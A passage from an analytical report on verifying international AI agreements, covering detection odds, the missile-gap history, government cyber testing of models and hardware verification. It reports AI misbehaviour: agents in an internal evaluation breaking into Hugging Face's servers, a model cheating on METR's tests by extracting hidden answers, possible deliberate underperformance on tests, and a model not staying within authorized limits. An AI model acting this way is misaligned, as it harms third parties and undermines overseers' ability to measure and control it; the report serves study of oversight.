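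A flag from the first method multiplies the odds of a violation by nine, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 30. The second method's flags are therefore more informative, even though it misses more violators. If only the second method were used, a flagged site would have a 38 percent chance of a violation. Waiting for both methods to flag a site would miss nine of the 20 violators.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one site in 500 is breaking the agreement, a site flagged by both methods has a 35 percent chance of breaking it. The calculation also assumes that the two signals are independent, but at an innocent site, a large new customer could explain both a burst of chip purchases and secretive work that worries an employee. If the second method flags 20 percent of the innocent sites already flagged by the first, rather than 2 percent, the chance falls from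 85 percent to about 36 percent.

By the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, a government should act on a 16 percent chance of a violation only if missing one is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 85 percent, it should act even if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. The rule allows different responses at the two levels. A false alarm does little harm if the government only asks the operator for its records, so it makes sense to request them after the first signal and hold back sanctions or a catch-up program until the second. But the second signal may arrive months later, when the training run is nearly over.

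### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials based a warning about Soviet missiles on what Soviet factories could produce, and it was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The CIA had drafted its first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles in 1954, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history of the CIA's search for Soviet missiles. Officials didn't begin to worry that the Soviet Union was ahead until 1957, the year the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

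Late that year, Air Force intelligence forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs for 1960, and the CIA forecast 100. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives four, and even then the Air Force forecast would be 125 times the actual number. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

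Part of the error was confusing how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy with how many it would deploy. Analysts projected what it could deploy, and politicians compared that with how many missiles the United States planned to deploy. The Defense Department did not start presenting an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do until January 1960. The figure of 500 may have been a reasonable ceiling, but using it as a forecast assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many missiles as they could. The same mistake is easy to make with data centers, because the hardware limits what a developer could train but doesn't determine what it will train.

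People who benefited from a high number also pushed it up. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in 1960, preferred the Air Force's figures. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

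Nor did the estimates converge as the date drew near. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified document from 1960, describes three possible Soviet programs, A, B and C. Under program B, the Soviet Union would be highly confident by about mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo, and under program A it would reach that point late in the year. Analysts were arguing about a difference of some months in a threat that did not exist on either schedule. A CIA memo of May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), recalls the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961:

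| Source | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

On September 21, 1961, a new national estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, attributes the "sharp downward revision" to new information. The CIA had forecast six to 15 times as many for that year, and even the lowest forecast, from the Army and Navy, was at least twice the new figure.

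Pictures of launch sites supplied much of that information. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, calls the CIA's efforts before the late 1950s guesswork and says the Corona satellites and other sources made the estimates credible. Corona flew several successful missions from the summer of 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, also supplied documents about the Soviet missile program's troubles. According to Weapons and Warfare, this material had no immediate effect because it contradicted what analysts expected and they were still unsure of Penkovsky. In terms of the calculation above, their prior was so high that good evidence changed their estimate only slowly.

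Analysts got better notice from flight tests than from factories. In September 1961, a memo published by the State Department reported that the Soviet Union was test-firing two new rockets. The timing and success of those tests made analysts confident that neither rocket would be in service as a weapon that autumn or winter.

Two recent works apply the missile gap parallel to AI and draw different lessons. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they think slower American development would let China win. An October 2026 article in Foreign Policy, summarized in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, starts from the 500-missile forecast but sees a different mistake today. It says Washington measures the race by how advanced each side's models are, while Beijing measures success by how widely its economy uses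 AI. If that is right, Washington could know everything about the best Chinese model and still misunderstand what the Chinese government is trying to achieve.

The parallel has limits. In 1957 American analysts had to guess at both Soviet output and deployment because they could photograph only part of the country. Today analysts can photograph large data centers anywhere and count most of the world's chips, so they are unlikely to misjudge the amount of hardware by a factor of 100. They could still be far off in estimating the capability that hardware produces, and satellite images can't correct that error.

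### Which signals say most about the future?

Relevance also depends on how far ahead a government is looking. If C(h) is a developer's capability h months from now, the relevance of an object X is I(X; C(h)), and the most informative X changes as h grows. Little is more informative about capability today than a good test of today's model. Two years from now, the developer will have replaced that model, probably several times, and will be training its successors at sites now under construction.

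A hypothetical example shows why a government needs to both test models and track compute. Laboratories A and B have equal compute, but A leads by seven months because its methods are better. B is building sites that will give it four times A's compute in two years, about the increase that Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site by 2028. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a fourfold advantage equals about 6.5 months of progress, so A will be only two weeks ahead by then if it keeps its edge in methods. An official who had only tested the models would predict a seven-month lead for A, and one who had only counted chips would predict a 6.5-month lead for B.

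Past experience is a poor guide to whether A would keep its edge. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, which suggests that leads persist. But American laboratories also had the most compute throughout, so the record doesn't show whether skill or hardware kept them ahead.

For forecasts a decade ahead, the most informative signals are further upstream, such as exports of the machines that make chips. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, projects that stopping exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older generation of chip-printing tools, could leave the United States making roughly 100 times as many AI chips as China by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. If the two countries' stocks of chips came to differ by the same ratio, and effective compute were still growing 13-fold a year,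 China would be nearly two years behind on compute alone. No test of a 2026 model could support a forecast that distant. But the forecast depends on assumptions about policy and China's own toolmakers, and using it to predict capability adds all the uncertainty about how chips translate into capability.

Forecasts are weakest when they extend to projects that have not physically begun. American predictions overestimated Soviet missile forces during the missile gap and underestimated them afterward, according to Wohlstetter (1974). He examined 51 predictions by two defense secretaries that included deployments the Soviet Union had not yet visibly started. For AI, construction visible to satellites supports forecasts of roughly the next two years, or much less if developers build as fast as Colossus was built.

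### When is detection timely?

Detection is timely if it leaves enough time for the response it is meant to trigger. If T is the time from the start of a violation until the damage is done, d the time until someone detects it and r the time the response takes, then detection is timely when

d + r ≤ T

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies this idea to nuclear material. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material could go into a weapon with little processing, and within a year if it would first need enrichment.

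For an AI agreement that bans undeclared training runs, T is the length of the run, because a developer that finishes has the weights and can copy them. Take a 90-day run and the kind of technical secretariat that Daley describes in War on the Rocks, and assume the following times:

- Records of chip use arrive every 30 days, so a run that starts just after a report goes unseen for a month.
- Analysts need 14 days to compare the records with chip inventories.
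- Inspectors need another 14 days to gain access to the site.
- Governments take 30 days to decide what to do and do it.

The total is 88 days, which leaves two days to spare. The same system would be a month too late for a run as short as DeepSeek's, which took 57 days. Weekly records would cut the total to 65 days, still too slow for that run. If the parties had agreed on the consequences in advance, as Daley recommends, and could carry them out within a week, the total would fall to 42 days, fast enough for both runs.

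The drawback of more frequent records is that, as Daley warns, even a series of aggregate reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Faster political decisions also save time but reveal nothing about the laboratory, so they may be the better option.

Larger clusters make the problem harder. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 13 hours, and 10^24, the cap in the MIRI draft, in under eight minutes. Real runs are slower, but no reporting system could stop a violation on that timescale. Enforcing a low cap at such sites therefore requires inspectors or technical controls to be in place before any run starts. The MIRI draft's requirement that on-site inspectors approve runs below the cap is a step toward this.

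A warning agreement needs different timing, because the response to a warning is to catch up. A government whose laboratories have spare chips could respond to a rival's training run with its own in perhaps two months. Without spare chips, it would need at least the 122 days that Colossus took to build plus 57 days of training, or about six months. Even if it learned of a rival's 90-day run on the first day, it would finish about three months after the rival. For that government, timely warning has to come from chip purchases or construction, despite the many false alarms they bring.

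After a model is released, the time left to act depends on who holds its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models worldwide to comply with sudden American export restrictions, according to Minval Politika's summary of the Foreign Policy article. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. In August, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over concern about its cyber abilities. After the release, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them had posted a version without its safeguards. A government that wanted to prevent this would have had to act before the weights were published.

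## When can outsiders observe what a model can do?

Capabilities come near the end of the pipeline, where, according to the claim, visibility is very low. This is true of a model that only its developer can use. Once the developer publishes the weights or sells access, anyone can try the model and learn something about its abilities. In July 2026, outsiders also learned what an unannounced model could do when it broke into another company's computers.

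### Published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, as often as they like, without the developer finding out. They can also retrain it or remove its safeguards, which lets them measure what the model can do, not just what its developer permits. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't change or withdraw such a model once it is in use. Two rival governments could therefore test the same file and compare their results.

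Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the agencies tested a hosted copy, and the hosting setup limited them to a few cyber tests. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the weights, so others can now run their own tests.

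One of the agencies' tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. With no successes in 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is far below the American models' rate of nearly half.

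The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by AISI. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The agencies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

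Governments can run such tests quickly. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after its release, and the Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model did. But governments don't always share what they learn. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

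Even with access to the weights, testers can disagree about how advanced a model is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI reached the same result on short tasks that each test one skill. But on AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks and many short tasks.

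Publishing a model has a serious drawback as a form of transparency for an agreement that limits dangerous capabilities, because other governments can test the model freely only once everyone else can use it.

### Models behind an interface

Customers of a hosted model test the whole product, which consists of the weights and any filters and limits the company has added. If the product refuses a request, the customer doesn't learn whether the model could have carried it out.

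In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked commercial models to analyze records of a break-in it was investigating (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The refusals showed what the commercial products would do for a customer, but not what the underlying models could do. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its analysis agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

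Safeguards can also distort comparisons between models. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A customer who ran the same tests on the public versions would probably have met more refusals from the American models and might have concluded that Kimi K3 was the strongest.

Whether outsiders should test an AI product with its safeguards on depends on the agreement. That test suits two governments that want to limit what criminals can do with public AI services. It is the wrong test if each is worried about what the other could do, since either government could ask its laboratories to remove the safeguards.

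### Tests with special access

Some developers give AISI access that customers don't have, such as early copies of a model or versions without safeguards. AISI's results from 2026 show how much testers can learn this way. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed a simulated attack, with Kimi K3 included for comparison.

| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
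|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
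| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones by any model. The first count for GPT-5.5 comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

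Ten runs is a small sample, and chance alone could easily explain why GPT-5.5's count rose from two to three within weeks. Mythos Preview's count doubled, but a gap at least that large in the newer version's favor would occur about 18 percent of the time even if the two versions were equally good. A real improvement is still likely, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial control systems, which the first version had failed to do.

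The two versions also confused people outside AISI. Epoch AI found that some evaluators had tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, while others had tested the much stronger April version. Both groups used the same name for the model. An agreement that relied on tests would have to identify the exact weights, because a developer can improve a model without renaming it.

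AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. It spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, had succeeded in every completed run. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

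Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That estimate applies only to this network, which was easier to attack than a real one in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that no security team responded to the attacks and that some of the usual Windows protections were off. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

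Both Astra models complete the Zero Energy attack every time, so their success rates can no longer show which is better at it. The median cost per successful run still differs, at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model would also get a perfect score, so AISI will need a harder network to measure it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The attack Hugging Face was investigating in July came from models OpenAI was testing. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

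| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI begins training several research models that it doesn't intend to release |
| July 11 | OpenAI's agents, taking part in an internal cyber evaluation, begin breaking into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
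| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full findings |

OpenAI (2026) initially attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, it said that the second model was an internal research prototype never meant for release. In its August findings, it attributed most of the intrusion to the prototype and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

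Hugging Face learned a lot about the attack without access to OpenAI. With records of more than 17,000 events, it correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It didn't know whether that system used a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither possibility was right, because the prototype was an internal model running with reduced safeguards.

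Outsiders could therefore tell from the damage that a model with this ability existed, but OpenAI had to tell them whose it was. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its model. Attribution would be harder if the developer had a reason to stay silent. A government that suffered a similar attack might not know whether it came from a rival's secret model or from one that criminals had downloaded.

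The incident is better evidence of real-world ability than the simulated networks are, since Hugging Face's systems were in use and had defenders, who detected the intrusion. But outsiders get this kind of evidence only when a developer fails to contain a model, so they can't infer from it how many equally capable models other developers have contained.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A test shows what a model managed to do with the tools, instructions and computing time that the testers provided. Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose q(e) is the model's success rate with a particular setup e, and C is the highest rate that any setup could achieve. Testers try only a limited set of setups, E, so

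max q(e) over the setups in E ≤ C

A better setup can raise the left side, but testers don't know how far they still are from C.

AISI's tests show how much the setup matters. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each of its short cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the simulated networks, where the limit is 100 million tokens, scores were still rising when models reached that limit.

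AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably also slightly understate what those models can do, because AISI didn't look for special ways to improve their performance. When a model's weights are published, other people can keep looking for years, so its measured ability can increase long after release even though the weights haven't changed.

Under a ban on a dangerous capability, testers can prove a violation much more easily than compliance. One legitimate success shows that the model has the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong setup or were unlucky. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. A full run of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones cost AISI $85, so 300 runs would cost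 about $25,000. A government could easily afford that, but the runs would cover only one setup.

A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognized a test and deliberately did worse would score below its true ability, and repeating the test wouldn't correct this. METR is also concerned that if future models show far fewer faults than Sol did, they may have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR believes that a conventional test before release can't determine which, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

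### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than any customer had. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to questions about its internal work. METR still couldn't determine how capable the model was.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. By cheating, METR means improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

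| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given, beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates describe tasks longer than any in the test. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data from several of the long tasks that are most informative.

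The choice can change the estimate by a factor of about 24. AISI calculates from METR's earlier results that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, though this is for tasks completed 80 percent of the time. At that rate, a 24-fold difference equals about 19 months of progress, more than twice the average lag between American and Chinese models. Two governments that agreed on every test run could still disagree by that much about what the model can do.

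Treating cheating as failure is the cautious way to establish a lower bound on a model's capability, since finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model can do the work. There is also a case for treating it as success, because finding hidden answers takes skill, and that skill may matter for an agreement on cyber capabilities.

METR nonetheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating. The trend is weak evidence about a model that might have broken it, and according to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already broken the trend in cyber security that spring.

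The evaluation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the review. METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Outsiders can't test a model its developer keeps private, and they may not know it exists. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Outsiders learned from the report that the model existed and had at least one serious flaw, but the report gave them no way to test what else the model could do. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover GPT-6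 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.1. News reporting also depends on people willing to talk to journalists and a press free to publish what they say, so it would reveal less about laboratories in some countries than in others.

Until a developer releases a model, its weights are a file on the company's computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A copy looks like any other large file unless someone can inspect it.

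A model produces outputs only when someone runs it, and only those who receive the outputs can observe what it does. A laboratory that uses a model for its own research can keep all the outputs inside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion became visible because the agents reached systems that belonged to someone else. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can see those too, but only the copies the developer chooses to release.

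OpenAI reported on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. No satellite image or public test could confirm that, or show whether other copies exist.

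## What does access inside data centers and laboratories make observable?

An inspector with access to OpenAI's storage systems could check something that nobody outside the company can: whether the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion is really encrypted, and who has opened the file. The file is the same for the inspector and the outsider, and only their access differs. Observability therefore belongs to an object together with a level of access:

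O(X, a)

where X is the object and a is the access an outsider has. Negotiators can do little about X, since weights will always be files and chip factories will always be large. They can change a, because governments can grant each other access in an agreement. The claim that visibility falls along the pipeline describes O(X, a) when a is close to zero.

### Three levels of access

Without a rival's cooperation, a government has to rely on satellites, spies and public information. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that these sources reveal broad features of the rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power. They doubt that even cyber espionage could reliably show the details of every computation in the rival's data centers.

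The next level is inspection of sites that a country has declared. Inspectors would count the chips and, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, install cameras to check that the chips stay there. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Inspection replaces an estimate of the hardware with a count, but it adds little information about training runs or models.

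At the third level, instruments or the chips themselves produce evidence about the work. The last column of the table assumes that these checks function as designed, although most are still in development.

| Stage | No cooperation | Inspection of declared sites | Technical checks on chips' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Existence and size | Output | No further gain |
| Chips | Sales and owners, roughly | Exact number and type on site | Signs of tampering |
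| Data centers | Large sites and their approximate power | Equipment and wiring | How hard the chips are working |
| Training runs | Almost nothing | Little | Size, methods and data |
| Weights | Published models only | Little | Whether a tested model is the one in use |
| Capabilities | Public products only | Little | Test results for a confirmed model |
| Uses | Public effects and incidents | Little | Large-scale uses at monitored sites |

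### The four facts a government needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, breaks the problem into four subgoals. Organizations first declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. Another government then has to establish that:

- the declared uses are accurate, so that a model really came from the training run its developer described;
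- the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test;
- the known clusters did no large amount of undeclared work;
- nobody has a large hidden cluster.

Someone who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of detecting a violation of each kind, then the chance of detecting a well-planned violation is roughly

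P ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Suppose the first three chances are 95 percent and the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 40 percent. Better tests at declared sites would leave P at 40 percent. A second, independent method with the same 40 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster would raise P to 64 percent. Baker and colleagues add that small violations of several kinds could together amount to a large one, and this rule does not account for that possibility.

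The framework covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This includes frontier training and mass deployment, but leaves out most individual uses of a finished model and the small clusters on which researchers develop new algorithms.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the promising methods into six layers. A complete layer would address all four subgoals by itself, so if one of several complete layers failed, the others could still work. Some stages are easier to observe with one layer than with another.

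| Layer | Source of evidence | Stages it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Training runs, weights, large-scale uses | Current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Training runs, large-scale uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, heat and similar measurements | Amount of work in training and use | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
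| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Any stage, including hidden sites and internal use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Any stage | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | Any stage, including hidden sites | Hard for third countries to check |

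Analog sensors can provide indirect evidence about a training run. A developer declares its work, and trusted chips rerun randomly chosen parts of it to check whether the results approximately match. Meters record how much power the developer's chips draw. If those chips used more power than the declared work needs, or took longer than they should have, they may also have been doing something else.

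*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related design with network taps, in which the inspected party holds the evidence and the other side later asks to check a random selection of it in a secure environment. Random selection limits the work of checking. If 1 percent of a developer's records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP divided into 100,000 parts, those checks would repeat 0.3 percent of the computation. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full speed could do that in less than three weeks.

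Power measurements leave more room for error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, leaving 1 percent of 90 days' computing unexplained would miss 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far too little for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, but nearly eight times the cap in the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

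The three layers that rely on people work best when many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for 20 people. Employees don't decide independently, since colleagues share loyalties and fears, but a report would still be more likely with more people.

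### Checking a computation without reading it

The technical layers share a problem, which is that the best evidence about a training run includes the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which both governments would help to build and guard, perhaps in a third country. It would work as follows:

1. While the developer's chips work, hardware in the chips or the network produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them, and both governments receive them.
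2. The developer later brings the actual code, training data and weights into the neutral data center.
3. Computers there confirm that this material matches the commitments, which shows that the developer hasn't substituted a different model.
4. The other government's tests, whose contents can also stay secret, run on the material.
5. Both governments receive the results, and the center deletes the data.

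This arrangement changes which stages of AI development outsiders can see. A foreign government could learn that a rival's unreleased model had passed a test, without obtaining the model or showing the rival the questions.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, and in places they suggest a few years might be enough. They reach this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

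Their proposal has gaps even inside a data center. The software can check only rules that people can turn into digital tests. The method also can't, by itself, verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, as those of AI agents often do. And neither government could prove that it had declared all of its sites.

Scher and Thiergart apply confidential computing, a security feature that isolates data while a chip processes it, to certified evaluations, in which one country tests another's model and both trust the result. Only code that both sides had approved would run, and neither would see the other's data. The system would also confirm that the tested weights were the same as those the developer had trained or was using, which would prevent mix-ups like the one over the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The certificate would prove which model was tested, but the score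 would still be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What is ready in late 2026, and what does it cost?

Governments could start counting chips, installing cameras, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers without new technology. Confidential computing already works at limited scale for less sensitive data, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

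That pilot didn't have to withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the inspected country would also control the building, and its companies might have designed the chips.

Network taps and recomputation have reached the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system to recheck the work of one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is trying to defeat verification mechanisms on servers with H100s. A rack holds dozens of chips, while the Colossus 2 data center has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, so most of the engineering would remain even after a successful pilot.

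A simpler check may be usable sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. The group could still answer users' queries, which involve little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange far more. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the developer's code, and they wouldn't learn what the queries were for.

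Comprehensive records built into chips, the neutral data center, and zero-knowledge proofs are all still research projects. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical way to prove a fact about data without revealing anything else, and Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale because they take too much computing. They estimate that developers could build and install external devices after several months of focused work, whereas new security features would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

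The research community is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of just over 100 researchers and engineers on how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that about 40 people attended what he calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. A 2024 grant round gave $4.1 million for work on devices that would monitor chips from outside, according to Baker and colleagues, and another funder expected to spend $2 million to $10 million in 2025.

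Installation would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. External devices would avoid that expense, but precise checks might need one for every chip. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Monitoring would also interrupt ordinary work. Chips fail often, and an operator who opens a sealed rack to replace one might need a foreign inspector to watch. Harack and colleagues don't know how much this would slow a data center down. They also consider using human assessors in the neutral center for cases that software can't settle. The assessors would answer each question only yes or no. Afterward they might be banned for some years from working for any government or leading AI company, because their memories can't be erased.

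### What inspection gives away

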